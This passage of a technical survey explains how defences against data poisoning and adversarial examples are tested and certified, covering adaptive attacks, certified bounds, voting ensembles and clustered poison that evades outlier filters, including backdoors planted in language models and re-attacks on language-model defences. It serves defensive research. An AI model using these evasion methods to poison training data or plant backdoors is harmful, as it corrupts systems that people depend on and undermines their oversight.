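Carlini, Athalye and colleagues warn against following the list blindly. They expect that some useless defences would satisfy every item, and note that some of the strongest known defences fail some items. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still follows the list, and describes AutoAttack, a popular bundle of four attacks with fixed settings, as a response to it. A fixed bundle makes results easy to compare, but its attacks aren't tailored to the defence under test.

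### Attacks that were adaptive only in name

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that the share of developers testing their defences with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They selected thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and attacked them again. Almost all of these defences had already been tested with adaptive attacks, but the new attacks reduced the performance of all thirteen below what the developers had claimed.

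Some defences remained partly effective when re-attacked. One that combines several detectors had its accuracy under attack fall from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another, with a false-positive rate of 5%. Tramèr and colleagues thought further attacks were unlikely to reduce its accuracy much more.

The detector in *The Odds are Odd* failed when re-attacked. It adds random noise to an image and checks how much the model's scores for each class shift. The paper claimed a 71.4% detection rate and had tested an attack built to withstand noise. Tramèr and colleagues split the detector's statistic into two parts, one that is high when noise often changes the prediction and one that is high when the model is unusually confident. Every attack tested in the paper raised one or the other. Some stopped as soon as the model made a mistake, so a little noise reversed the result, while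 others made the model abnormally confident.

The new attack chose an ordinary image from another class as a target and altered the input until the model gave both nearly the same scores. This reduced detection to 17% in one configuration and 10% in another. When the attackers also averaged over the noise, detection fell to zero, so the detector rejected clean images more often than manipulated ones.

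Many of the developers' attacks optimized the wrong objective, a flaw that more computing power would not have fixed. One attack was designed to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, but it could do that by raising every class's score equally, which leaves the prediction unchanged.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. AutoAttack had been run on four of the same defences, and on two of them it succeeded only partially, while their own attacks succeeded completely. *AutoAdvExBench* later tested whether AI agents could carry out adaptive attacks, and in early 2025 the best agent had a 21% success rate on 51 implementations of published defences. That figure is probably out of date, because AI models have improved greatly since then. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that twelve language-model defences also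 failed when re-attacked, although most had near-zero attack success in their original evaluations.

### A study that included poisoning

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) tested defences against both test-time attacks and poisoning. A graph neural network classifies items partly by the links between them, and an attacker can add or delete links after training or, in a poisoning attack, before it. The researchers sorted 49 published defences into categories and, before running any experiments, chose seven to attack. Their adaptive attacks lowered a summary measure of robustness by 40% on average compared with the usual static attacks, and the drop appeared in both the test-time and the poisoning experiments. Almost half of the defences did worse than a plain model with no defence.

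One of the seven, Jaccard-GCN, works much like a poison filter. It deletes links between items with dissimilar features, because earlier attacks tended to add such links. An attacker can get past it by adding only links it would keep. The first working attack on it took about half an hour to develop, compared with three days for another defence, SVD-GCN.

Mujkanovic and colleagues then published the altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences. A defence that fails on any of them is not robust, and its developers can learn this without designing an attack. Passing is much weaker evidence, because in 15 of 16 comparisons the most effective attack on a defence was the one designed for it. SVD-GCN would have partly passed the test if the attack designed for it had been left out. *GPromptShield* (2026) still uses the collection, but it is a static test for any defence published now, because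 its attacks were designed for older defences. A similar library of poisoned datasets that evaded earlier filters would give new filters a first test that takes little effort to run.

### What changes when the attack comes before training

A test-time attacker searches for a weakness in a model that stays the same throughout the search. A poisoner has a harder problem, because each change to the poison can change the filter, the data that survives it and the model. In the notation introduced earlier, with $A(\theta)$ for the attack success of a model with parameters $\theta$, the poisoner's problem is

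$$\max_{\mathcal{D}_p} A(\theta),\qquad \theta=\text{Train}\bigl(\{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}: s_\beta(x,y)<\tau\}\bigr),\qquad \beta=B(\mathcal{D}),\qquad \mathcal{D}=\mathcal{D}_c\cup\mathcal{D}_p$$

Evaluating $A$ even once means fitting the filter and training a model. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 search steps. If each step required a one-hour training run, the search would take between four days and more than a year. Researchers therefore use shortcuts, such as designing the poison on a smaller model or estimating how a change in the data would carry through training. Mujkanovic and colleagues also left out computationally intensive parts of a defence during the search and restored them for the final test. These shortcuts probably produce weaker attacks than a direct search would, so a poison filter that survives them has passed an easier test than an image defence that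 survives thousands of direct search steps. Real attackers need just as much computing for a direct search, but some of them have more available than an academic group does.

The poisoner also has an advantage that a test-time attacker lacks, because poisoned near-copies can raise one another's kernel density scores, just as they can fool a nearest-neighbour filter. Suppose a defender used the kernel density score to filter training data, and a class contained 5,000 clean images and 50 nearly identical poisoned ones. Each poisoned image would get a score of about 0.01 from the other copies alone, however little it resembled the clean images. Whether that would get it past the filter depends on the threshold.

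A poisoner also has to move before the defender, as Souly and colleagues pointed out, whereas a test-time attacker responds to a finished defence. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) studied tools that people use to alter their own photos before posting them, in the hope of spoiling any facial recognition model trained on them. Here the poisoners are protecting their privacy, and the "defender" is the company collecting their photos. Once the company has copied the photos, it can run the public tool on other people's photos and train a model to resist the alterations, or wait for a newer model that they don't fool. One tool, Fawkes, came out in July 2020 and was ineffective against a facial recognition model published the following March. The users also couldn't find out whether their poison had worked.

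The defender gains more from moving last when the data stays useful for a long time and the filter changes often. Faces change slowly, so a company can keep using old photos and ignore new ones. The owner of a spam filter needs recent mail. If the owner keeps the same poison filter from one retraining to the next, later attackers will have had time to study it, and a spammer with an account on the service can see which messages get through. An adaptive test is therefore most realistic for a published filter that stays in use, and may be too harsh for data collected before the filter existed.

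Finally, training is random, and when Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked a defence called ProGNN, some of their poison worked only if the victim trained the model with the same random seed they had used. They solved this by designing the poison against several models trained with different seeds.

### The checks, translated

The 2019 rules need some adjustment before they can be applied to poison filters:

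| Test-time check | Version for a poison filter |
|---|---|
| State the threat model | Include the clean data the attacker sees, control of labels, and the poison budget as both a count and a share |
| Attack the whole system | Fit the filter on the poisoned dataset, remove what it flags, train the model and measure attack success |
| Try several kinds of attack | Report the most successful attack for each target and budget |
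| Success rises with the budget | Let the attacker leave part of the budget unspent |
| An unlimited budget gives 100% success | Let the attacker write nearly all the data and choose its labels |
| More search makes no difference | Double the search steps or the number of surrogate models |
| The attack works with fixed randomness | Give the attacker the victim's seed, then test with new seeds |
| The attack works without the defence | Train on the same poisoned data without filtering |
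| Report accuracy and false positives without an attack | Run the filter on clean data, and give the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1% |

The budget check changes the most, because adding poison can make an attack easier to detect and therefore less successful. The attacker would then use less poison than the budget allows, so Mujkanovic and colleagues counted every attack found at a smaller budget as available at all larger ones.

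The unlimited-budget check needs a stopping point, since no filter can work when an attacker has written almost the whole dataset. Mujkanovic and colleagues stopped measuring at the point where a model that ignored the links would have been more accurate. The equivalent for a poison filter is the point where the defender would do better to train on a small trusted dataset instead. A clean-label attack may fail even with an unlimited budget and a sound test, so testers should let the attacker change labels for this check.

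If an attack's success varies from one training run to the next, the best of twenty attacks may have come first because of a lucky random seed. This risk hardly arises with a fixed, non-random model. Testers should choose the attack using one set of runs and report its success on another.

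## Worst-case bounds: what can be proved about a filter without running attacks

An adaptive test can show that a filter fails, but it can't show that the filter would stop every attack, because a better attacker might succeed. Suppose the best known attack on a filtered spam classifier raises its error rate to 20%. The worst-case error rate is then at least 20%. A certificate is a proven upper limit on the worst case. If the certificate is 35%, the worst-case error rate is between 20% and 35%. Finding a stronger attack or proving a tighter upper limit would narrow that range.

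### Deriving an upper limit

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, derived a certificate for a defender who filters the data and then trains a linear classifier. The attacker knows the clean data and the filter, and adds $\epsilon n$ poisoned examples to $n$ clean ones. The filter keeps examples inside a region $\mathcal{F}$ and removes the rest. In the simpler version of the argument, the defender fixes $\mathcal{F}$ in advance, so the poison can't change it.

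The bounds measure harm by hinge loss. A model with weights $\theta$ gives each example a margin $m=y\langle\theta,x\rangle$, where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the loss $\ell(\theta;x,y)$ is $1-m$ or zero, whichever is larger. The loss is zero when the margin is at least 1, and at least 1 when the model misclassifies the example. An average loss of 0.07 therefore means an error rate of at most 7%.

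The argument runs as follows:

1. Replace the model's average loss on new data with its average loss on the clean training data. The two are close if the dataset is large enough.
2. Add the loss on any poison that passes the filter. Losses are never negative, so this can only raise the total.
3. Assume that the defender trains on all the clean data, including the clean examples that the filter would remove.
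4. Let the attacker choose the poison to maximise this total, knowing that the defender will then choose the model that minimises it. Poison outside $\mathcal{F}$ has no effect, so the worst case is

$$M=\max_{\mathcal{D}_p\subseteq\mathcal{F}}\;\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_c\cup\mathcal{D}_p}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

5. Swap the maximum and the minimum. The attacker now moves second, after seeing the model, which can only help. The swapped expression is therefore at least as large as $M$.
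6. For a fixed model, each poisoned example adds its own loss to the total regardless of the others. The attacker's best choice is to submit $\epsilon n$ copies of whichever accepted example has the highest loss. This gives

$$M\le\min_\theta U(\theta),\qquad U(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_c}\ell(\theta;x,y)+\epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{F}}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

Every choice of $\theta$ gives an upper limit on $M$. If some model has an average clean loss of 0.03 and a loss of at most 0.2 on every example the filter accepts, then 30% added poison can raise $M$ to at most $0.03+0.3\times0.2=0.09$. A stricter filter shrinks $\mathcal{F}$ and so reduces the second term.

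To find the lowest upper limit, Steinhardt and colleagues start with an arbitrary model. They find the accepted example with the highest loss, record it, and adjust the model to reduce $U$, repeating these steps $\epsilon n$ times. The smallest value of $U$ reached is the certificate. The recorded examples form a candidate attack, and training on them gives a lower limit on $M$. They proved that if the loss is convex, so that training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, the two limits converge as the dataset grows.

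Steps 1 and 3 are approximations, and the certificate holds only if both are good. Step 3 requires that removing clean examples hardly changes the model, though it is often described as requiring that the filter removes few of them. In the paper's illustrations, each of two filtering rules discards about 30% of the clean data. A stricter threshold lowers the certificate but makes step 3 harder to justify, so reports should give the filter's false-positive rate with the certificate.

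The bound also concerns average loss on ordinary inputs, so it covers indiscriminate attacks but not backdoors, which needn't raise that average.

### True class centres and poisoned ones

Steinhardt and colleagues applied the method to a filter with two rules. The "sphere" rule, described earlier, measures distance from the class average, or centre. The "slab" rule measures distance only along the line joining the two class centres, because that direction matters most for telling the classes apart.

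In the first test, the filter used the true centres, which a real defender wouldn't know; in the second, it estimated them from the poisoned data. The image datasets were MNIST-1-7, with 13,007 handwritten 1s and 7s, and Dogfish, with 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish.

| Dataset | Centres | Added poison | Highest test error found | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | True | 30% | 4% or less | 7% |
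| Dogfish | True | 30% | 4% or less | 10% |
| MNIST-1-7 | Estimated | 30% | 40% | No useful limit |
| Dogfish | Estimated | 30% | 22% | No useful limit |

With the true centres, the candidate attack came very close to the upper limit on training loss, so a cleverer attacker could raise that loss only a little further. The remaining gap in test error, between 4% and 7% on MNIST-1-7, arises partly because hinge loss also penalises correct answers with a narrow margin. Two simpler attacks did worse. The label-flipping attack was too weak, and the gradient-based attack seemed to get stuck.

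With estimated centres, error on both datasets started at 1%. The attackers put almost all the poison at a single location, which moved the centre of one class and rotated both the line between the centres and the slab. The filter then accepted poison far beyond the other class's centre that the original slab would have excluded. The sphere rule alone did not exclude this poison.

Finding this attack required a specialised search. At the same 30% budget, a gradient-based attack by Koh and colleagues raised the error on MNIST-1-7 by only 7.5 percentage points. A tester who tried only the gradient-based attack would have badly underestimated the danger.

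Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image datasets when the poison was 5% or less, because so little poison can't move the centres far. But this certificate is weaker than the one for fixed filters, because the proof that the upper and lower limits converge no longer applies. Part of the calculation also uses random sampling to find the worst way to divide the poison among locations, and if the sampling misses it, the calculated limit could be too low.

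The contrast is a strong reason to estimate a filter's parameters from trusted data. With even a modest trusted sample, a defender could estimate the class centres fairly well and build a filter close to the safer version.

### Why text was easier to poison

Text datasets were vulnerable even when the filter used the true centres. On IMDB, a set of 25,000 reviews labelled as positive or negative, adding 3% poisoned data raised test error from 12% to 23%. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's 89,527 different words, most of which have little to do with whether a review is positive. These words give the attacker many ways to change a review without moving it outside the accepted region.

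The certificates were also much less informative on both IMDB and Enron, a set of 4,137 emails, because the upper limit was far above the damage from the best attack. The upper limit allows for impossible documents that contain fractions of a word. The attack had to round its ideal documents to whole numbers of words, which probably weakened it. The worst case for IMDB is therefore at least 23%, but how much higher is unclear.

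Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, investigated why poisoning does much more harm on some datasets than on others. They ran four leading attacks on linear classifiers without a filter, using 3% poison. The attacks usually did about equally well on any one dataset, but error rose by less than 4 percentage points on MNIST-1-7, about 9 on Dogfish and over 30 on Enron.

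"What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?" proves that, for Gaussian data, a linear classifier resists poisoning when the classes are far apart, each class varies little, and the attacker has only a small region in which to place poison. A filter can change only the size of that region. Good results on MNIST-1-7 may therefore be due more to the digits than to the filter, and a certificate for one dataset is weak evidence about another.

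### Certificates from a vote

Another kind of certificate applies to individual predictions and works with neural networks. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training data into $k$ parts, train a separate model on each, and let the models vote on every input, without trying to find the poison. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part using only the example's contents, so adding or deleting one example affects one part and changes at most one vote on each input.

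Suppose 50 models vote on an email, with 30 for "spam" and 20 for "good", and a tie counts as "good". Each vote that the attacker changes reduces the lead by two. After four changes the result is 26 to 24, still spam, but a fifth makes it 25 to 25 and the email passes as good. The certificate for this email is therefore four. In general, if the winning label $c$ has $n_c$ votes, it is

$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\left(n_{c'}+t_{c'}\right)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

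where $t_{c'}$ is 1 if label $c'$ would win a tie against $c$ and 0 otherwise. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, so this email is safe from four added examples but only two altered ones.

The guarantee doesn't require clean training data. If the attacker made no more changes than the certificate allows, the vote gives the same answer it would have given without those changes. The guarantee also covers backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, as long as the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data.

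The certificates are small, however, and accuracy suffers because each model is trained on so little data. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's 50 models classified 70.2% of test images correctly without an attack. Half of the test images were certified against nine insertions or deletions, fewer than the 150 poisoned images Qi and colleagues used in their backdoor attacks on the same dataset. Using 250 models reduced accuracy to 55.7% and the median certificate to five. On the much easier MNIST digits, 3,000 models achieved 93.4% accuracy and a median certificate of 509.

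The guarantees are much stronger if the attacker can change labels but not images, because every model can then safely learn from all the images and use only its own share of the labels. With 1,000 models, the median certificate on CIFAR-10 was 392 changed labels, with 89.0% accuracy.

A defender could combine voting with a poison filter and preserve the guarantee by running the filter separately on each part, provided it always gives the same result on the same data. If the defender instead filters the whole dataset first, one poisoned example could change what the filter removes from many parts, and so change many votes.

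### A guarantee of detection

None of these certificates promises that a detector will find the poison. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, claim such a guarantee for a method they call the Conformal Separability Test. It compares a suspect dataset with one known to be clean:

1. Train one model on each dataset.
2. For the item being tested, list the plausible labels under each model, meaning those that pass a chosen statistical threshold.
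3. Flag the item if the two lists have no label in common.

In their illustration, an attacker wants an image classifier to label military jets as airliners when the image contains a small magenta square. They call an attack "effective" on an image if "airliner" is implausible under the clean model and is the only plausible label under the poisoned one. The two models' lists of plausible labels then can't overlap, so the test flags the image.

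This bounds the share of poison that the test misses, but only for attacks that meet the definition, and an attack can succeed without meeting it. If the poisoned model ranks "airliner" first but "fighter" remains plausible, the jet still passes as an airliner. The lists overlap, however, so the test misses the poison. An attacker who knew about the test could aim for this result. The definition also leaves out attacks that add new examples instead of altering existing ones.

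The guarantee doesn't cover false alarms in practice. Esfandiari and colleagues prove that non-overlapping lists are rare when the two datasets are statistically independent, but in their experiments the suspect dataset is the clean one with poison applied, so the two are closely related. They therefore rely on measured false-alarm rates. The table gives the results for a visible patch on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs, with ranges where the result depended on the threshold:

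| Dataset | Poison rate | Attack success | Poison missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100% | 1.2–1.4% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 98% | 6.2–6.6% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 69% | 48–49% | 0.4% |
| GTSRB | 1% | 100% | 1.4–14.3% | 0% |
| GTSRB | 0.01% | 88% | 27–44% | 0–0.2% |

The third row is the most worrying, because the attack worked more than two-thirds of the time and the test missed nearly half the poison. The test did better on Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack that makes small changes to many images so that the model misclassifies one chosen image. It missed 9% of the poison and wrongly flagged 3% of clean items, although the attack succeeded only 35% of the time.

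All these rates come from static attacks. For the patch attack, Esfandiari and colleagues used 500 poisoned and 500 clean items held out of training, so the results don't show what would happen if a defender cleaned a training set with the test and then trained a model on the rest.

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on any such guarantee. Its theorem concerns a detector that must decide whether a dataset contains a backdoor and is given the exact distribution of clean data. If the number of possible examples is infinite, every detector does no better than random guessing on some combination of clean data and backdoor. If the number is finite, detection is possible in principle, but the amount of training data required grows with that number. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has $256^{784}$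 possible versions, so the theorem rules out universal detection in practice for all but very small tables of data.

The two results are compatible because Esfandiari and colleagues restrict the attacks they consider, while Pichler and colleagues allow almost any. Detectors can still work well on particular kinds of attack. But any guarantee of detection has to assume something about the attacker, and an adaptive test should use attacks designed to violate that assumption.

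### Why large models still need attack tests

The minimax bound of Steinhardt and colleagues doesn't hold for neural networks, whose loss isn't convex. An attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum, which the proof doesn't allow for. Calculating the bound also requires the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using it to compare filters at the design stage, not to guarantee a deployed system.

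Voting works with neural networks but takes a lot of compute. A vote among $k$ models can't certify against more than $k/2$ changes. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in language models with 250 documents, so certifying against that many would require at least 500 models, each pretrained on its own small share of the data.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, avoided most of this training by fine-tuning 500 copies of an existing model with a billion parameters, each on 100 of 50,000 examples. The task was to choose the right software tool for a request. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to switch the models' vote to a different valid tool. The models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. Running all 500 in turn on one graphics processor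 took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. The certificate covers only the fine-tuning data, since poison in the original model's training data would affect every copy.

Longer text is harder to certify because one changed token can alter every token after it. In a test with 20 models fine-tuned on human preferences, Ghitu and Wicker could guarantee only that the first six to eight tokens of an average answer would stay the same if an attacker changed one training example. If the attacker changed nine, they could guarantee about one token at most. When they ruled out a specific harmful answer instead of every possible change to the answer, they could guarantee 20 tokens or more against one changed example.

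*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) doesn't need hundreds of models. It calculates a range that contains every set of parameters that training could produce after any permitted change to the data, then checks the model's behaviour across that range. The range may include parameters that no real attack could produce, so failing to get a certificate doesn't mean that an attack exists.

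For the same reason, a small certificate can make a defence look weaker than it is. Ghitu and Wicker therefore also ran an existing attack that inserts a chosen name, such as Tesla, into a model's answers. With a tenth of the preference data poisoned, the attack succeeded up to 49% of the time on a single model but less than 6% of the time on the vote of 20 models. A certificate from 20 models can cover at most ten changes, so the only evidence of protection with that much data poisoned comes from the attack test. The attack was static and designed for single models, and an attacker who knew about the vote might do better.

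## Attacks built to pass outlier filters

Few outlier filters have a useful certificate, so most of the evidence about them comes from attacks. The study by Koh and colleagues, released in 2018 and published in a journal in 2022, is a good model for such tests. They built three attacks to get past five common filters, ran the actual filters on the poisoned data, and retrained the classifier on what was left.

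### One attack against five filters

The main targets were linear classifiers trained on two text datasets, the Enron emails and the IMDB film reviews. Without poison, the classifiers made errors on 3% of Enron test emails and 12% of IMDB test reviews. The attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data, or about 124 emails for Enron, and chose both the contents and the labels. Each filter then removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. (It does this even when there is no poison, so it always costs some clean data.)

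| Filter | What makes an example suspicious | How the attacks get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | It is far from the average of its class | Keep the poison within the allowed distance |
| Slab | It is far from that average along the line joining the two class averages | Keep the poison within the slab |
| Loss | A model trained on all the data fits it badly | Cluster the poison, or plan for the model that the defender will learn |
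| SVD | The dataset's main patterns don't account for it | Cluster the poison |
| Nearest neighbours | Its fifth-nearest neighbour is far away | Cluster the poison |

The attacker didn't know which of five filters the defender would use, so the same poison had to get past all of them. Koh and colleagues tested it against each filter separately and scored the attack by the lowest error rate. An attacker who knows which one filter the defender uses has fewer restrictions to satisfy and can probably do more damage than the study reports.

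### Why clustered poison looks normal

A handful of examples can strongly affect some filters. A nearest-neighbour filter will accept a strange email if the dataset contains enough near-copies of it. Clustering similar examples also works against the SVD filter, because a large enough group becomes one of the dataset's main patterns. It helps against the loss filter too, because fitting fifty similar examples reduces a model's total loss more than fitting one isolated example.

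A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy. A more serious worry for the attacker is that clustering might make the poison less harmful. Koh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, it doesn't. Suppose that:

- the defender trains a support vector machine (a linear classifier trained with hinge loss) or a logistic regression model to separate two classes;
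- the region of examples that the filter accepts is fixed;
- within each class that region is convex, meaning that any average of accepted examples is also accepted.

Then, if the attacker can produce a model with some number of poisoned examples, they can also produce it with at most that many examples placed at only two locations, one for each class.

In a support vector machine, for example, training ends at the model where the pulls of all the examples balance. A poisoned example with a positive hinge loss pulls in proportion to its features, so two poisoned spam messages have the same combined pull as two copies of their average. If one message contains the word "invoice" four times and the other doesn't contain it at all, the attacker can replace them with two messages that each contain it twice. Because the accepted region is convex, a filter that accepts both original messages also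 accepts their average.

The theorem allows fractional numbers of copies, which a real attacker must round. It also assumes that the accepted region is fixed, but the filter is refit to data that includes the attacker's points. Koh and colleagues argue that refitting usually helps the attacker, since clustered poison tends to look more normal afterward. With more than two classes, an attack on a support vector machine may need more locations, up to $k(k-1)$ for $k$ classes, or 90 for the ten digits.

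Clustering also makes the attack much easier to compute, because the attacker searches for the best contents of two distinct emails instead of 124.

### Turning the filter into a constraint

Clustering doesn't defeat the distance and slab filters. They rely on class averages, which a small amount of poison can hardly move. But this stability also makes them predictable. The attacker can calculate the averages from the clean data, work out what the filter will accept, and search for the most harmful poison inside that region:

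$$\max_{\mathcal{D}_p\subseteq\mathcal{F}_\beta}L(\hat\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{test}}),\qquad \hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta L(\theta;\mathcal{D}_c\cup\mathcal{D}_p),\qquad \beta=B(\mathcal{D}_c)$$

Here $L$ is the average loss and $\mathcal{F}_\beta$ is the accepted region. This is simpler than the poisoner's full problem, given earlier, because $\beta$ depends only on the clean data and the attacker assumes that the filter removes no clean examples. The attacker uses these simplifications only to search for poison. In the tests, the filters were fitted to the clean and poisoned data together, as they would be in practice.

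With 3% poison on Enron, recalculating the accepted region during the search raised the final error by only a few percentage points more than keeping it fixed. Keeping the region fixed weakens the attack much more with large amounts of poison. With 30% poison on MNIST-1-7, the gradient-based attack raised error by 7.5 points when it recalculated the region, but only 1.1 points when it didn't.

Even the simplified problem is hard, because the poison affects test error only through the model the defender trains on it. The influence attack estimates how a small change to a poisoned example would change the trained model and, in turn, the test loss. It then moves the example in the direction that most increases that loss. If the example leaves the accepted region, the attack returns it to the nearest accepted point. Each step takes a lot of computation, and the search can get stuck at a poor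 solution.

The other two attacks start by choosing a bad model for the defender to learn, which Koh and colleagues call the decoy parameters. A good decoy makes many errors on the test set but still fits the clean training data fairly well, since otherwise a small amount of poison couldn't make the defender learn it. To find candidates, the attacker reverses the labels of test examples, adds copies of them to the clean data and trains a model on the result. The attacker uses these mislabelled examples only to produce the decoy and doesn't include them in the poison.

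Once the decoy is fixed, finding the poison is much easier. The KKT attack, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for an optimum, looks for two poison locations, one in each class, that minimise

$$\lVert g_c+\epsilon_+\,g_+ +\epsilon_-\,g_-\rVert^2$$

Here $g_c$ is the clean data's average pull at the decoy, meaning the gradient of its loss there. The terms $g_+$ and $g_-$ are the pulls of one poisoned example at each location, and $\epsilon_+$ and $\epsilon_-$ are the amounts of poison in each class. The formula leaves out regularisation, a penalty on large weights. If the sum is zero, the pulls balance and the defender's training ends at the decoy.

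The decoy also helps the attacker evade the loss filter. Which examples this filter removes depends on the trained model, which in turn depends on the poison. An attacker who knows roughly which model the defender will end up with can require the poison to have a low loss under that model. The min-max attack adds this requirement to the attack that Steinhardt and colleagues developed for their certificates, so it considers only examples that the decoy fits well.

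With text, the attacker also has to round word counts to whole numbers. The attacks round at random, so a count of 0.01 becomes 1 about once in a hundred times. Rounding scatters the cluster and can push messages outside the allowed distance. Koh and colleagues therefore limited the expected distance after rounding, and used each rounded message two or three times to keep the poison clustered.

### A slow attack can make a filter look safe

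All three attacks got past the filters on Enron, and the two that used decoys did the same on IMDB:

| Attack | Enron error | Time to reach 17% on Enron | IMDB error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 3% | – | 12% |
| Influence | 18.3% | 286 minutes | Too slow to run |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27 seconds | 27.8% |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 28 minutes | 29.2% |

The times are for attacks on the distance filter. The influence attack took over 600 times as long as the KKT attack, even though only the influence attack used a graphics processor. A tester who had only the influence attack would have been limited by the attack rather than by the filter. If they had stopped it after an hour, they would have reported an error below 17%. On IMDB, they would have had no result and might have concluded that large datasets are hard to poison.

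Speed also lets the attacker try more options. On Enron, the KKT attack tried 48 decoys, each with seven ways of dividing the poison between the classes, and kept the best result. Reports of attack tests should therefore include how long the search ran and, ideally, a plot of error against time. If the error was still rising when the search stopped, the test hadn't found the most error that even that one attack could cause.

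Weak attacks are just as misleading as slow ones. The older attacks failed against these filters, and partly adapting an attack brought limited improvement. Koh and colleagues made an older gradient-based attack keep its poison within the distance and slab limits, but without clustering or the improved rounding, and it never raised the Enron error above 10%. The min-max attack without decoys also reached only 10.0% against the loss filter, compared with at least 23.7% with them. Either weaker attack could fairly be called adaptive, since it accounts for some of the filters, but a tester who relied on it would have underestimated the possible error by more than half.

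An attacker who controlled only the labels did little damage. In a test against only the distance filter, adding mislabelled copies of real emails equal to 3% of the clean data raised error by about 2 percentage points. To do serious damage, the attacker also had to choose the contents of the emails.

### What the filters still achieved

The distance filter was essential, because without it an attacker can place poison so far from the clean data that a few examples change the model arbitrarily. The slab and loss filters each reduced the error on Enron by a few more percentage points. The nearest-neighbour and SVD filters did almost nothing to weaken Koh and colleagues' influence attack, so running more filters doesn't always give more protection.

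The two image datasets largely resisted the influence attack, as their certificates suggested. With 3% poison, error rose from 1% to 8% on Dogfish and hardly changed on MNIST-1-7. The slab filter clearly reduced the attack's effect on both datasets. With 1% poison and no slab filter, error reached 4% on MNIST-1-7 and 8% on Dogfish. With the filter, error was 5% on Dogfish and stayed close to its level without poison on MNIST-1-7.

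The result for MNIST 1s and 7s doesn't show that images in general are safe, because telling a 1 from a 7 is unusually easy. When Koh and colleagues used all ten digits, the min-max attack produced an error of 13.7% against the loss filter and 15.2% against the distance filter.

### When the attacker's assumptions are wrong

The strongest objection to these results is that the attacker knew so much, including the clean training data, the test set and the details of training. The study partly addresses this objection by changing the defender's choices after the attacker had settled on the poisoned data.

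The later version of the study added tests in which the attacker couldn't see the test emails and used the clean training data instead. On Enron, the error caused by the attacks fell by about 7 percentage points for the influence attack, 6 for the KKT attack and 5 for the min-max attack, which then caused an error of 19.0%. Knowing the exact test set helped, but an attacker who wants to cause errors in general doesn't need it. The study didn't run a similar test in which the attacker lacked the clean training data. The researchers expected that a different sample from the same source would work nearly as well if it was large enough.

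They also varied the strength of the defender's regularisation from a tenth of what the attacker expected to ten times as much. Against the distance filter, stronger regularisation generally increased the error, even though regularisation limits how far any one example can change the model. This was apparently because the model could no longer fit both the poison and the clean data, and did worse on the clean data. Weaker regularisation made the influence attack less effective. At the lowest setting, that attack caused less than 10% error, while the min-max attack still caused 22%. A tester who used only the influence attack could have wrongly concluded that the defence worked.

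When the defender trained with a single pass through the data instead of finding the exact optimum, or used logistic loss instead of hinge loss, the attacks did much less damage against the loss filter but remained effective against the other four. The loss filter's scores come from a trained model, so an attacker who guesses the training method wrong may submit poison that the actual model fits badly.

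That gives a defender some reason to keep the training method secret, but the benefit may not last. Koh and colleagues suggest that attackers could leave a larger safety margin by choosing poison with an even lower loss under the decoy. A tester should try an attack with that margin before concluding that the loss filter protects against an attacker who is unsure of the training method.

All of these experiments used linear models, for which training has a single best solution that the attacker can calculate. Neural networks have no such single solution, and the researchers left open how well their attacks would work on them. They expected that more sophisticated filters would stop these attacks, and that new attacks could defeat those filters. One filter they thought worth attacking was SEVER, which removes examples that have an unusually large effect on the model during training.

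### A learned detector and an incomplete break

A more sophisticated filter can learn what clean data looks like. *De-Pois* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presented a detector of the same name that uses a generative model to expand a small set of trusted examples. It then trains a neural network, called the critic, on the enlarged set and flags any example the critic gives a low score. Chen and colleagues described the detector as "attack-agnostic" because it doesn't depend on knowing the type of poisoning. Its average accuracy was above 0.9 in tests on four types of attack.

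Those four types differ in their goals and methods, but all of them predate De-Pois, so none of them targets the critic.

Anani, Ghanem and Abdel Khaliq (2022), in *Breaking the De-Pois Poisoning Defense*, did target it, using a very simple method on MNIST. They altered each image in one step along the critic's gradient, to make it look clean, and in another along the classifier's gradient, to make the classifier mislabel it. In a second version the attacker couldn't see inside either network, and instead trained copies to imitate their outputs. The table shows how many altered images the critic caught:

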